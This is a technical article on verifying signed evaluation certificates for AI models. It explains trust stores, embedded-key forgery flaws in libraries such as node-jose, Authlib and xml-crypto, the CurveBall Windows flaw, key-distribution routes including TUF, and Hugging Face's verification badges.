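A stranger can generate a fresh key pair and sign a malicious package. The signature passes, but the program refuses the package because the key isn't in the folder of trusted keys. Qin and colleagues point out that this part of the argument needs no cryptographic assumption. The stranger's chance of getting the package accepted is exactly zero unless somebody has tampered with the folder.

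The stranger could instead supply the public key of a publisher whose key is in the folder. This meets the second condition, but the stranger then needs a valid signature under a key that somebody else generated, which is the EUF-CMA game. Because the operator fixed the acceptable keys in advance, the folder restores the condition that the embedded key removed, and the security of Ed25519 matters again.

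Qin and colleagues also ran the attacks, and the strict program refused all 1,000 packages signed with fresh keys and all 1,000 with forged signatures. Their full run of 5,000 simulated attacks took under five seconds on a workstation, which suggests how little computing time a fresh key takes to make. The trials are a useful test that the program looks in the folder, but they are no evidence about the strength of Ed25519, since nobody would expect to break it in a thousand tries. The paper's claim that the strict program stops forged and altered packages "with probability 1" is slightly too strong, because its own bounds allow a tiny chance that someone breaks Ed25519 or SHA-256.

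In another experiment, three sites with different folders got packages from the same shop, and all three refused a package from a rogue publisher. Qin and colleagues then added that publisher's key to one site's folder. That site accepted the same package with the same signature, while the other two still refused it.

A hospital should not copy some features of the design for evaluation certificates. By default, the program only warns about an unknown key and installs the package anyway, so an operator who never turns on the strict setting gets little protection from packages signed by strangers. The signature also doesn't cover the file's optional field for the signer's name. Anyone could write "Calder" there, so the hospital should display the name it stored beside the matching key.

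A plain set of keys would also let any testing firm in the set sign as Calder. The hospital's trust store prevents this by tying each issuer's name to that issuer's own key.

### What an embedded key is good for

If the program has a trust store, a key in the envelope does no harm. The program can use it to find the matching stored key, much as it would use a key identifier.

Even without a trust store, the key is useful for detecting accidental damage, because the signature check will fail if a disk error or a bad transfer changes part of the record. An unsigned SHA-256 digest would catch the same accidents, so this alone is a poor reason to add a signature.

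A supplied key can also link records. Suppose the hospital receives a certificate for Heron-2 in November and one for its successor in March, and both signatures can be verified with the same key. Then the same party presumably signed both, provided that nobody has stolen the private key and that nobody can construct a second key to fit an existing signature, which some signature methods allow. If Calder confirms over the phone that the November certificate is genuine, the hospital has good reason to accept that the March one also came from Calder. Without the call, it knows only that the same party signed both certificates, and that party could be the developer.

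### Libraries that accepted the supplied key

Programmers have repeatedly made the mistake of trusting a key supplied with the signed data, often in widely used libraries. One source of trouble is JSON Web Signature (JWS), the format for login tokens. A token's header may contain the signer's public key in a field called `jwk` (Jones, 2015), but the standard's ten steps for validating a token do not specify where the program should get the key. The standard is stricter about another field, which holds a chain of public-key certificates. The recipient must validate that chain and reject it if any part fails.

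Jones also reasons that when trust in a token depends only on a key, the header fields that identify the key need no protection against changes, because switching to another key will make validation fail. That is true if the attacker keeps the old signature. If the attacker replaces both the key and the signature, validation will succeed unless the program separately checks whether it trusts the key.

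Cisco's open-source library node-jose did not make that check. *CVE-2018-0114 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes how an attacker could remove the original signature, put a new public key in the header, and sign with the matching private key. These are the last steps of the Heron-2 forgery. An attacker could use them to forge a login token for someone else's account.

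Cisco fixed the problem by changing the default. According to the release history in Socket's *node-jose*, version 0.11.0 (November 2017) rejects embedded keys unless the programmer sets the option `allowEmbeddedKeys` to true. Deno's documentation for a separate library, jose, describes a similar arrangement, in which the programmer has to opt in to checking with an embedded key.

The flaw came back in 2026 in Authlib, a Python library, in a form that a careful programmer could miss. *PYSEC-2026-287* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a program that took the key identifier from a token and looked it up in its own list of trusted keys. If the identifier was unknown, the lookup returned nothing, and Authlib silently used the key in the token's header instead. An attacker could therefore have a token checked against their own key by putting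 that key in the header and making up an identifier.

In the hospital's case, the developer would write "calder-2026-z" and attach its own key. The hospital would accept the forgery even though its code consulted a trust store. OSV rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10 and lists version 1.6.9 as the first fixed release. It recommends that the program stop with an error when it finds no key. NVD's *CVE-2026-27962* (2026) records the same flaw and links to the patch.

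The two databases differ on how far the JWS standard is to blame. NVD attributes the node-jose flaw to following the standard. OSV states that Authlib violated the standard, which it says calls the `jwk` field "NOT RECOMMENDED" and requires the key to come from the application. Neither account fits the standard's text well. The text makes the field optional and does not specify where the key must come from, so a library could follow every listed step and still accept a forgery.

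Another library, jose, had a related fault in the same month. OSV's *CVE-2026-34240* (2026) reports that versions before 0.3.5+1 could try a key from a token's header even when that key was not in the trusted key store. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-34240*, a notice from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, advises users who could not update at once to reject any token with a key in its header unless the same key is already in the store. Qin and colleagues use the same rule for robot packages.

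### Keys inside XML signatures

Business and government systems use signatures in XML, an older text format for structured data, for documents and logins. An XML signature can include the signer's key or public-key certificate in an element called `KeyInfo`. W3C's specification describes the signature as a way to associate a key with data, but does not specify how to associate the key with a person or institution.

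Hirsch and Datta (2013) warn in *XML Signature Best Practices* that a signature may pass mathematically with the key in `KeyInfo` and still not deserve trust. They recommend that the program first establish trust in the key, then check the signature, and only then process the files and instructions that the signature refers to. The order also matters because an XML signature can contain instructions that take hours to run or even execute code, and a stranger can get a program that accepts any key to run them.

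A handout from NCC Group, a security firm, goes further and recommends ignoring `KeyInfo` where possible and having the calling program supply the key. It criticises library functions that do all the checking and only then return the key they used. By the time the caller can decide whether to trust the key, the library has already processed the whole document.

Tenable's *CVE-2024-32962* reports that the JavaScript library xml-crypto accepted any certificate in `KeyInfo` by default. The library used that certificate even when the programmer had configured a specific one for checking signatures. A hospital could have loaded Calder's certificate into the library, tested it successfully on genuine records, and not noticed that the library would use a forger's certificate instead. Miggo's *CVE-2024-32962* lists the affected versions as 4.0.0 up to, but not including, 6.0.0.

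Testing with genuine certificates cannot reveal any of these faults, because the embedded key and the stored key are the same. The hospital should also test that its program rejects a forged certificate containing a newly generated key.

### Self-signed roots and the Windows flaw of 2020

A root certificate looks like an exception. It is the public-key certificate of a certification authority at the top of a chain, and the authority signs it with its own private key. The certificate therefore contains the key used to check it, yet browsers accept it.

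Browsers accept an authority's self-signed root certificate because the maker of the browser or operating system put a copy in the trust store before the user visited any website. The self-signature adds almost nothing, because anyone can generate a key pair and produce a self-signed certificate in the name of a famous authority, and its signature will also pass the check. A trust store could do the same job by listing the authority's name and public key with no signature.

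Trend Micro's *A Technical Analysis of CurveBall (CVE-2020-0601)* describes how Windows handles a website's certificate chain when it ends in a self-signed certificate. Windows checks the signatures and then searches the system's own store for a matching root. In early 2020, that search had a serious flaw.

The flaw involved elliptic-curve keys, which use a value called the generator in addition to the private and public numbers. In the small-number version of Ed25519, the public key was the generator, 2, raised to the power of the private key. Standard curves fix the generator, but the X.509 format allowed a certificate to supply its own. Windows compared the supplied root's public key with the stored one and ignored the generator.

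This made it possible to find a private key for somebody else's public key. Calder's public key was 2⁷, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. An attacker who can't work out the 7 can choose 3 as a private key and look for a generator whose cube leaves 13. That takes only a short calculation:

- 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, so the attacker raises 13 to the 4th power.
- 13⁴ leaves 18, which becomes the new generator.
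- 18³ leaves 13, which is Calder's public key.

The attacker now has a private key, 3, that matches Calder's public key when the generator is 18. Signatures made with this key pass when checked with 18 but would normally fail with 2. On a real curve, the attacker does the same thing with points. If *Q* is the authority's public key, the attacker picks any number *d* and computes a new generator *G*′ = *d*⁻¹*Q*, where *d*⁻¹ is the number that undoes multiplication by *d*. This makes *dG*′ = *Q*.

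The attacker put the authority's public key and the new generator into a self-signed root, and used *d* to sign a certificate for, say, a bank's website. The signature passed because Windows checked it with the attacker's generator. Windows then found a root with the same public key in its store and trusted the chain. Kudelski Security (2020) stresses that the mathematics was sound. Windows had mistakenly treated a modified root as the stored one.

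The US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 January 2020. NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020) lists Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 and 2019 as affected, along with programs that relied on them to check web connections, signed emails or signed software. The patch made Windows compare the curve parameters as well as the key. Trend Micro explains that if the parameters differ, Windows checks the signature again with the actual stored root.

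Windows consulted its trust store but checked the signature with parameters supplied by the sender. A hospital can avoid this by using the supplied key only to find a stored copy, and then checking the signature with that copy and all of its stored parameters. Ed25519 also has a fixed curve and generator, so a certificate does not need to include either.

### Names derived from the key

Some systems make the issuer's name depend on its key, so that a key in the certificate can be checked against the name. Kuri (2025), in *Vouchsafe*, describes one for disaster zones and other places without a working network. A name in this system has a readable label, a full stop and a SHA-256 digest of the public key, written in letters and digits. Calder's might be

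`urn:vouchsafe:calder.k7m2qx...`

Every signed statement includes the issuer's name and public key. The verifier hashes the key, compares the result with the digest in the name, and then checks the signature. Nobody can use a different key with Calder's full name without finding one that has the same digest, which is infeasible.

The digest does not cover the label, though. The developer can generate its own key, attach the label "calder", and get

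`urn:vouchsafe:calder.p3vd5a...`

Both names are valid, and nothing in either shows which one belongs to the testing firm. Including the label in the digest wouldn't help, because the developer would compute the digest of "calder" and its own key.

Kuri writes that a statement's authenticity becomes "a property of the data alone". This is right if the issuer is whoever holds the key behind the full name, but the data alone can't show the hospital that the holder is Calder. The system requires the verifier to supply that outside knowledge through its own list of trusted names and the purposes for which it trusts each one. A statement has no effect unless it connects to that list.

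The design is sound if the hospital's contract with Calder includes Calder's full name, which contains a digest of its public key. The hospital can then take the public key from the certificate, because the contract has already fixed which key will match. But staff need to compare the whole digest. Each character has 32 possible values, so a developer who wants to match only the first six would have to generate about a billion key pairs on average, which an ordinary computer can do in hours.

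The did:key format, which some digital credentials use, drops the label and writes the entire public key as the name, so a forger can't make the name itself look like "Calder". But the name is a long string beginning with "did:key:", and the hospital still has to learn from somewhere else which string is Calder's. If the record also has a separate display name, the forger can put "Calder" there, as before.

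In both systems, changing the key changes the name. Calder could therefore replace its key only by telling every verifier the new name or by signing the new name with the old key.

### Accepting the key seen at first contact

Another approach, called trust on first use, is to accept an issuer's key the first time it appears, store it, and refuse any different key later. SSH, the usual program for logging in to remote computers, works this way. It shows the user a digest of an unfamiliar computer's key, stores the key if the user accepts it, and warns if the key later changes.

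Whether the hospital stores Calder's real key depends on which certificate arrives first. Suppose ten developers each send it a certificate in Calder's name, and one of the certificates is forged. If a genuine certificate arrives first, the hospital stores Calder's real key and catches the forgery. If the forged one arrives first, the hospital stores the forger's key, accepts the inflated score and rejects the nine genuine certificates.

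If the order is random, the forger comes first one time in ten. A forger who knows how the hospital works can improve those odds by hurrying. The nine rejections should at least alert the hospital, if somebody investigates them instead of assuming that Calder has a technical problem. If the forger is the only developer the hospital deals with, nothing will conflict with the false key.

The outside knowledge here is the assumption that the first contact was genuine. That is often reasonable for SSH, where an administrator may first connect to a new computer over the office network and an attacker would have to be on that network then. It is much less reasonable for evaluation certificates, because the party with the strongest motive to cheat usually makes the first contact. The method is sound if the hospital gets its first certificate from Calder through a channel that the developer can't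 alter.

### A fingerprint published elsewhere

Calder could also publish a SHA-256 digest of its public key, known as a fingerprint, and include the key itself in its certificates. The hospital would hash the supplied key and check that the result matches the published fingerprint. Finding a second key with the same digest is infeasible, so a genuine fingerprint identifies Calder's key as well as a copy of the key would. The fingerprint is also short enough to print in a contract or read out over the phone.

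The hospital has to find the fingerprint without relying on the certificate. If the certificate contains a link to "Calder's fingerprint page", the developer can replace it with a link to its own page. The JWS standard (Jones) has a similar header field, which gives a web address where the recipient can fetch the signer's public-key certificate. The standard requires the recipient to use a secure connection and confirm the server's identity. This prevents anyone from altering the key in transit, but a forger chooses the web address and can meet the requirement by registering calder-certificates.example and setting up a secure site there.

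A fingerprint on Calder's real website is much better, as long as the hospital already knows the address. The hospital then relies on its browser's trust store, on the authority that vouched for the website, and on Calder to keep intruders from editing the page. If the address came from the developer's sales brochure, the hospital is relying on the developer again.

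## Getting the issuer's key to the verifier by a separate route

However Calder sends out its public key, the hospital needs something genuine to start from, such as a web address in its contract or a program from a supplier it trusts. Before choosing a route for the key, the hospital should ask:

- What must it already hold?
- What would an attacker have to take over to substitute another key?
- How will Calder's next key arrive?
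- Can the hospital check certificates without a network connection?

Offline checking matters because hospitals often keep important systems off the internet, and an auditor may want to check a certificate after Calder's website is gone.

### A key built into the checking software

The simplest route is to put Calder's public key in the program that checks certificates, along with Calder's name and the benchmarks it is allowed to certify. The program doesn't look anything up, so it works offline and would keep working if Calder closed.

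The hospital must start with a genuine copy of the program. To substitute a key, an attacker would have to break into the supplier's build server or download site, or into the hospital's own computers. Someone with that much control could just as easily make the program print "valid" every time, so building in the key adds little risk. But the hospital must not get the program from the developer of Heron-2, who could offer a free "Calder certificate checker" containing the developer's own key. This would be the embedded-key forgery again, with the key in a different file.

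Replacing the key is harder because Calder's next public key arrives only with a software update. A hospital that updates once a year could reject genuine certificates for months. Calder can avoid this by generating its next key pair early, asking the supplier to include both public keys in the software, and keeping the spare private key locked away.

The program can also read the key from a separate file. NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* describes this for AICR, a command-line tool that checks signed packages of deployment files rather than evaluation scores. An administrator exports the public key once from the cloud service that holds the signing key. Colleagues can then use the exported file to check packages without access to that service.

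Even with a local key file, AICR may need the network. By default, it also checks proof that the signature is in a public log. This check requires a file of trusted keys, which AICR downloads if it has no saved copy, so an administrator has to save one before disconnecting the computer. A hospital that needs offline checks should test them with the network cable unplugged, since a program may need more than the issuer's key.

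### A root that signs issuer keys

A hospital that deals with thirty testing firms may not want to collect thirty keys. Suppose an authority called Northgate confirms the identity of each testing firm and signs a public-key certificate for it. The hospital then stores only Northgate's main public key, called its root key.

Northgate would normally keep the matching private key offline and use a second key pair for daily work. That gives a chain of two public-key certificates:

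1. The root key signs a certificate for the daily key, under the name "Northgate Evaluators".
2. The daily key signs a certificate for Calder's key.

Calder can attach both to its evaluation certificate and let the developer deliver everything together. The developer can't usefully change the chain, because the hospital checks it starting from a key the hospital already holds.

RFC 5280, the internet standard for X.509 certificates, sets out the procedure, called path validation. Its inputs include the chain, the current date, and the name and public key of a trust anchor. The program starts with the anchor's name and key as its "working" name and key. For each certificate in the chain, it then does the following:

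1. Check the signature with the working key.
2. Check that the certificate is in date and that the authority hasn't revoked it.
3. Check that the certificate names the working name as its issuer.
4. Unless this is the last certificate, check that it allows its owner to sign other certificates.
5. Take the owner's name and key from the certificate as the new working name and key.

In the example, the working key starts as Northgate's root key, becomes the daily key, and ends as Calder's key, which the hospital uses to check the evaluation certificate. The full procedure also handles policies and chain-length limits.

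The fourth step prevents an ordinary certificate owner from acting as an authority. If a program skipped it, the developer could get a Northgate certificate in its own name and use the matching private key to sign a certificate for "Calder". Internet Explorer had this fault until 2002, so the owner of any website certificate could issue certificates for other people's sites.

RFC 5280 leaves the choice of anchor to the verifier. Written as a function, the procedure is

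Validate(chain, date, anchor).

If the developer sends a chain from an invented "Northgate", the first signature fails when the hospital's program checks it against the real Northgate key, but passes if the program takes its anchor from the top of that same chain. A programmer can therefore follow all five steps correctly and still accept a forgery.

A valid chain shows that Northgate tied a key to a name. As with a stored key, the hospital still has to compare that name with the issuer in the evaluation record. It should also prefer an authority that certifies only evaluators, because an authority for ordinary businesses would certify Heron-2's developer under its real name. That certificate would give the hospital no reason to accept the developer's test results.

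An attacker who wants to replace Calder's key with another needs one of Northgate's private keys or a way to fool Northgate's staff. Each extra root in the hospital's store gives the attacker another authority to target, unless the hospital limits what each root can certify. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browsers accepted them because DigiNotar's root was in their trust stores.

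To deliver a new issuer key this way, Calder gets a public-key certificate for it from Northgate and attaches that certificate to later evaluation certificates. The hospital doesn't have to change anything. A new root key for Northgate would have to reach the hospital by another route, such as a software update. The hospital can validate the certificate path offline, but it will then miss any recent revocation.

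### Adding a root without removing the old one

Many programs come with a root already installed, and adding another may not replace it. AICR, for example, has a built-in root for Sigstore's public signing service. Organisations that run a private signing service can use the `--trust-root` option to make AICR accept packages signed there.

NVIDIA explains that setting the option adds the private root to AICR's built-in public one. AICR then accepts packages that pass under either root, although an administrator could reasonably expect it to accept only those that pass under the private root. Anyone with a suitable online account can sign through the public service, so a stranger's signature can still pass.

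The administrator has to name the wanted signer separately:

```
aicr verify ./package \
  --trust-root ./hospital_root.json \
  --require-creator builds@hospital.example
```

NVIDIA keeps both roots so that one command can check an organisation's own packages as well as NVIDIA's. The option's name can mislead users because it sounds like a restriction.

The same thing could happen with evaluation certificates if a hospital adds Northgate's root to a general-purpose library that already trusts a hundred web authorities. The hospital should test the finished program with a certificate that chains to one of the built-in roots and names an unapproved issuer. If the program accepts that certificate, adding Northgate's root hasn't stopped it from trusting the other authorities.

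### A key set at the issuer's web address

Calder can instead publish its public keys in a file on its website. Guan (2026) proposes this in *AEX* for a related kind of record. AEX is an extension for hosted language models that attaches a signed statement to each answer, linking the answer to the user's request. The verifier takes the issuer's web address from the statement, adds the standard ending `/.well-known/aex-keys.json`, and downloads the file.

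For Calder, the file could look like this:

```
{"keys": [
  {"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
   "kid": "calder-2026-a", "x": "T3vR8k..."},
  {"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
   "kid": "calder-2027-a", "x": "mW40sd..."}
]}
```

The format is a JSON Web Key Set. Each entry contains the key type, an identifier (`kid`) and the public key (`x`). The hospital finds the entry whose identifier matches the one in the certificate.

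Guan stresses that finding a key this way is no reason to trust its issuer. The developer could publish a key set at its own address, so the hospital needs a separate rule about which issuers it accepts. Guan suggests several such rules, and the most useful here is a list of approved addresses. The hospital copies `https://calder.example` from its contract and refuses to fetch keys from anywhere else.

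Guan also requires the issuer's address to match the address of the service the user called. That makes sense for AEX, because the user chose the service and wants a statement from it. The rule would be harmful for independent evaluations. The hospital gets Calder's certificate from the developer's website, so the rule would reject Calder's certificate and accept one the developer had signed itself.

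An attacker who wants to replace Calder's key has to take over Calder's web server or its domain name, or get a false website certificate from an authority that the hospital's software trusts. Control of the domain name is enough, because authorities automatically issue website certificates to whoever controls a domain. The attacker might need only an hour of control if hospitals save the false key and keep using it. A cautious hospital would have a staff member approve each new key before its program uses it.

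New keys otherwise reach verifiers quickly. Calder adds a key to the file, and verifiers get it the next time they download a copy. Guan recommends that verifiers keep a saved copy for as long as the web server's caching instructions allow, and download a fresh one if a certificate's key identifier is missing from it. They should limit how often they make these extra downloads for each issuer. Otherwise an attacker could send thousands of certificates with made-up identifiers and make the hospital's program request Calder's file for each one.

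Old keys have to stay in the file while certificates signed with them are still in use. If Calder last signs with `calder-2026-a` on 31 December 2026 and its certificates last a year, it has to keep publishing that key until the end of 2027. A hospital with a saved copy of the file can check certificates offline, but only those signed with keys in that copy. AEX has a separate result, `key_unavailable`, for when the verifier can't get the right key. The hospital's program should also report this case separately, so that nobody mistakes a network failure for a forgery.

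Guan built a prototype and tested it with simulated services on a local testbed. Those tests are evidence that the procedure can work as written, but not that issuers will keep their key files available for years.

### A list of approved issuers kept by a third party

A trade body or regulator could publish a signed list of evaluators, with each one's public key and the kinds of test it may certify. The hospital would hold the publisher's key, use it to check the list, and look up Calder's key there. European Union countries publish similar signed lists of companies that provide legally recognised electronic signatures.

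A list and a root both let the hospital rely on someone else to identify Calder, but the list also shows every approved issuer in one place. Northgate could sign a false certificate in Calder's name and show it to only one hospital. Calder could more easily notice a false entry in a public list, if everyone gets the same copy. The list-keeper can also withdraw approval by deleting an entry, although hospitals with old copies won't know it was deleted.

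AICR uses a small list of this kind for test evidence. Outside contributors run the tool's validation tests on a configuration, sign the results and submit a file that points to them. The project keeps an allowlist with classes for its own systems, partners and community members. If a signature is genuine but the signer isn't on the list, the project shows the result as "reported" and doesn't count it as corroboration.

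The allowlist identifies signers by their login accounts rather than by keys. For partners and community members, it contains only the first 32 characters of

SHA-256(login provider + line break + account name).

Listing signers by digest keeps personal email addresses out of the file, but anyone who already knows a signer's account can compute the digest and find the entry. Each contributor's files go in a folder named after the same digest.

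NVIDIA warns of a gap in the automatic checks. One check recomputes the digest from the signer's name in the submitted file and confirms that the file is in the right folder, but it doesn't check that the named person signed anything. A separate program checks the signature, but for now a failure produces only a warning. A stranger could therefore pass the folder check by writing an approved signer's name in a file and putting the file in that signer's folder. Project maintainers review each submission before accepting it, so they may still catch the problem.

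To substitute a key in a regulator's list, an attacker would need to obtain the regulator's signing key or get a false request approved. Getting a false request approved may be easier. Someone could register a company called "Calder Evaluation Ltd" and apply with real paperwork, or phone the regulator pretending to be Calder and report a change of key. When the real Calder changes its key, it has to wait for the regulator to confirm the request and publish a new list. Hospitals can check certificates offline with a saved copy of the list, though it may still include a firm that the regulator has since removed.

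### Signed key metadata with thresholds

If one person at the regulator holds the key that signs the list, a thief who gets that key can replace every issuer's key. The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Cappos and other researchers designed for software updates, reduces this risk by dividing signing among several roles and requiring more than one signature for the important roles. It can deliver any kind of file, so a regulator could use it to distribute a list of evaluators' keys.

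TUF uses four main kinds of signed file:

- The **root** file lists the public keys for every role and the number of signatures that each role needs, called its threshold.
- The **targets** file gives the digest and length of each file on offer, such as `calder.json`, which would contain Calder's public key and permitted benchmarks.
- The **snapshot** file gives the current version number of the targets file.
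- The **timestamp** file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, perhaps after a day.

A simplified root file for the regulator could be:

```
{
  "version": 5,
  "expires": "2027-12-01",
  "roles": {
    "root": {"keys": ["r1","r2","r3","r4","r5"],
             "threshold": 3},
    "targets": {"keys": ["t1","t2","t3"],
                "threshold": 2},
    "snapshot": {"keys": ["s1"], "threshold": 1},
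    "timestamp": {"keys": ["m1"], "threshold": 1}
  }
}
```

The hospital's program comes with one genuine root file. Suppose the official who holds r2 leaves and the regulator replaces that key with r6. Version 6 of the root file then needs signatures from at least three of the keys in version 5 and at least three of those in version 6. The holders of r1, r3 and r4 can meet both requirements because their keys are in both versions. A hospital that still has version 3 downloads versions 4, 5 and 6 in order and checks each against the one before, so it can catch up after a long time offline without anyone delivering a new key by hand.

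After updating the root file, the program downloads the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, checks their signatures and version numbers, and then checks `calder.json` against its digest.

Some arithmetic shows what the threshold is worth. Suppose each root key has a 2% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. With a single key, the risk of a takeover is 1 in 50. With five keys and a threshold of three, it is

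10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078,

or about 1 in 13,000. The regulator can also lose two keys and still sign a new root file. But the calculation depends heavily on independence. If all five officials keep their keys on laptops that the same IT department manages, one break-in could expose them all.

An attacker with two of the three targets keys, plus the snapshot and timestamp keys, could insert a false key for Calder without the root keys. The snapshot and timestamp keys are easier to steal because they usually sit on a server that signs automatically. A thief with only those two couldn't add a false key but could hide changes from hospitals.

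The expiry dates protect against an attacker who controls the hospital's network but has no keys. Suppose somebody steals Calder's key, and the regulator removes it from the list on Monday. The attacker could keep sending the hospital Sunday's files, which all have valid signatures. If the timestamp expires after a day, the hospital's program will detect by Tuesday that it isn't getting current files. Version numbers stop the attacker from sending files older than the ones the hospital has already received.

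This protection makes long periods offline harder to handle. Once the timestamp expires, a disconnected hospital must either stop accepting certificates or risk using an outdated list. The hospital could fetch fresh files on a connected computer and carry them across, or the regulator could set a longer expiry period.

Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own trusted keys, and AICR relies on this. The command `aicr trust update` downloads the keys, and AICR can then use the saved copy offline. NVIDIA notes that Sigstore changes signing keys a few times a year. If a check fails with an error about the certificate chain, the saved copy may be stale, and running the command again will refresh it.

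### Hugging Face's token and the missing public key

Hugging Face has twice attached tokens to evaluation scores, and both times outsiders have had difficulty checking them. In the first system, an automatic evaluator ran tests on models and added the scores to their model cards (the pages that describe them). The card recorded whether a score was verified in an ordinary line of text, which anyone able to edit the card could have typed. In *Test*, a trial edit to one of these cards, Hugging Face employee lewtun marked seven scores `verified: true` with no token, and another with the token `1234`.

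A token could solve this if nobody but Hugging Face could make a valid one. In Hugging Face's *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, a bot asked a model's owner to accept an edit adding tokens to the automatic evaluation results, so that they would stay listed as verified on the company's leaderboard. *Repository Cards*, the manual for Hugging Face's programming library, included `verified` and `verify_token` as optional fields.

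The token returned in a new format in 2026. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports the launch of a system in which benchmark pages collect scores from model pages and rank them. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score needs only a benchmark, a task and a value. The token is optional:

```
- dataset:
    id: calder/clinical-questions
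    task_id: default
  value: 81.2
  verifyToken: q7LxB2...
```

A result needs a valid token to get a "verified" badge. Hugging Face ties this to running the test on HF Jobs, its service for running programs on its own computers, with the evaluation software Inspect AI. The rule doesn't require someone other than the developer to order the test.

The manual calls the token "cryptographic proof" but doesn't name the method, give a public key or explain how an outsider could check it. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes how programs can download the rankings. The fields listed for each row include a true-or-false value called `verified` but not the token or a key, so outsiders can see the platform's verdict but can't repeat the check.

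Hugging Face may have a public key that isn't listed in these manuals. Or it may use a message authentication code, which is a tag made and checked with the same secret key. The company then couldn't give outsiders the key without also letting them forge tokens. Until Hugging Face publishes a key and a checking procedure, a hospital has to trust the badge without checking it.

The badge can still be useful. The hospital must already know Hugging Face's web address, and an attacker would have to take over the platform or find a fault in its token check. But the hospital has to look at the live page, because the developer could easily edit a saved copy or a screenshot. The hospital also can't check the badge offline, or at all if the platform closes.

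So far there has been little to check. Blanco (2026) reports in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, an article on a web host's blog, that VIDRAFT, the organisation behind the FINAL-Bench model, examined the official leaderboards in October 2026. It found that 44 of the 49 official benchmarks had results, with 1,108 rows from 102 organisations. None of the rows, including the 44 in first place, was marked as verified.

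VIDRAFT competes on these leaderboards and led 11 of them, so it isn't a neutral observer. But the count doesn't make VIDRAFT look better, since its own results were unverified too, and anyone can repeat the count through Hugging Face's public interface. Blanco reports that VIDRAFT led one board by only 0.05 points, so a tiny change to an unsigned score could have reversed the order.

### EvalEval's checkmark

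The EvalEval Coalition, which runs a public collection of evaluation results, uses "verified" in a different sense, for a checkmark meant to show that an organisation's numbers came straight from that organisation. According to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, an organisation gets the checkmark by submitting results through an account that belongs to its Hugging Face group.

The checkmark is based on an account login, and the reader gets no signature to check. Someone who stole a Calder employee's login could submit a false score in Calder's name without Calder's signing key. If Heron-2's developer submits its own scores, the checkmark shows that they are the developer's claims, which is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone else ran the test.

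The two marks can appear to conflict. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a program that copies scores from the collection to Hugging Face with a link to the full record. The program fills in the benchmark, task, score and date, but its documented output has no `verifyToken`. The same score could therefore have a checkmark on EvalEval's site and no "verified" badge on Hugging Face. A buyer who sees "verified" beside a score should check whether the word refers to the account that submitted the result or the computer that ran the test.

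### Choosing a route

| Route | What the verifier holds beforehand | What an attacker must take over | How a new issuer key arrives | Works offline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the software | A genuine copy of the program | The program's supplier or the verifier's computer | Software update | Yes |
| Root that signs issuer keys | The root key and limits on its use | An authority's private key or its identity checks | In a new chain with the certificate | Yes, but without recent revocations |
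| Key set on a website | The issuer's address and the web authorities' roots | The issuer's server or domain, or a web authority | The issuer edits the file | With a saved copy |
| Approved list | The list-keeper's key | That key's private half or the approval process | The list-keeper publishes a new list | With a saved copy |
| TUF metadata | A genuine root file | Enough root keys, or enough targets keys plus the snapshot and timestamp keys | Newly signed metadata | Until the metadata expires |

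A hospital that deals only with Calder should get Calder's key from Calder when they sign their contract, and store that key directly. A root or an approved list would add another organisation that an attacker could fool, and would save almost no work. If Calder changes keys often, the hospital can instead store the address of Calder's key set and have someone approve each new key.

With many evaluators, direct exchange soon becomes impractical. If 200 hospitals each need keys from 30 testing firms, they must make 6,000 exchanges. With a shared root, the authority deals once with each firm and each hospital, for a total of 230 exchanges. A root that certifies only evaluators is probably the best choice here, because new firms can join without the hospitals changing anything, and the chain can travel with each certificate. An approved list is better if the hospitals also want to see which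 firms may certify which tests.

A regulator should publish a list of approved firms and distribute it through TUF. One false entry could mislead every hospital in the country, so it is worth finding several officials to hold keys and bringing enough of them together to sign. Hospitals also need to notice quickly when the regulator removes a firm, and TUF's short-lived timestamp lets them do so. The regulator could print a digest of the first root file in an official publication, so that hospitals can check the copy that came with their software.

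## Checking a certificate: key identifiers and the refusal of foreign keys

Once the hospital has Calder's public key in its trust store, a program can check Calder's certificates without asking anyone for help. The store entry should contain more than the key:

```
{
  "key_id": "calder-2026-a",
  "issuer": "Calder",
  "algorithm": "Ed25519",
  "public_key": "T3vR8k...",
  "may_sign": ["application/vnd.calder.eval+json"],
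  "tests": ["Calder Clinical Questions"],
  "valid_from": "2026-01-01",
  "valid_to": "2027-12-31",
  "revoked": false
}
```

The developer delivers Heron-2's files and the certificate in its DSSE envelope. The program works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

```
check(envelope, model_files, today, store):

1. Parse the envelope strictly.
     on failure: MALFORMED
2. entry = the store's entry for the envelope's keyid
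     if there is none: UNKNOWN_KEY
3. key = entry.public_key;  method = entry.algorithm
4. Check the signature on PAE(payload type, payload)
   with key and method.
     on failure: BAD_SIGNATURE
5. record = the payload, parsed strictly
     on failure: MALFORMED
6. Check that entry allows this payload type, issuer
   and test, and that record.key_id = entry.key_id.
     on failure: OUT_OF_SCOPE
7. if entry.revoked: KEY_REVOKED
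   if today is outside entry's dates: KEY_EXPIRED
   if today is after record.expires: CERTIFICATE_EXPIRED
8. if there are no model files: MODEL_NOT_CHECKED
   if their digest is not record.model_sha256: MODEL_MISMATCH
9. ACCEPT
```

The errors are separate because the hospital's staff need to respond to each one differently. `UNKNOWN_KEY` may just mean that Calder has started using a new key, which staff should then get by the usual route. After `BAD_SIGNATURE` they should ask for a fresh copy, and after `MODEL_MISMATCH` they should ask the developer which version it sent. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), which proposes signed records for the data that AI search systems store, requires verifiers to distinguish an unsupported version, an unknown key, an invalid signature and several kinds of mismatched content. Detailed errors give a forger little help, because checking a signature with a public key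 involves no secret.

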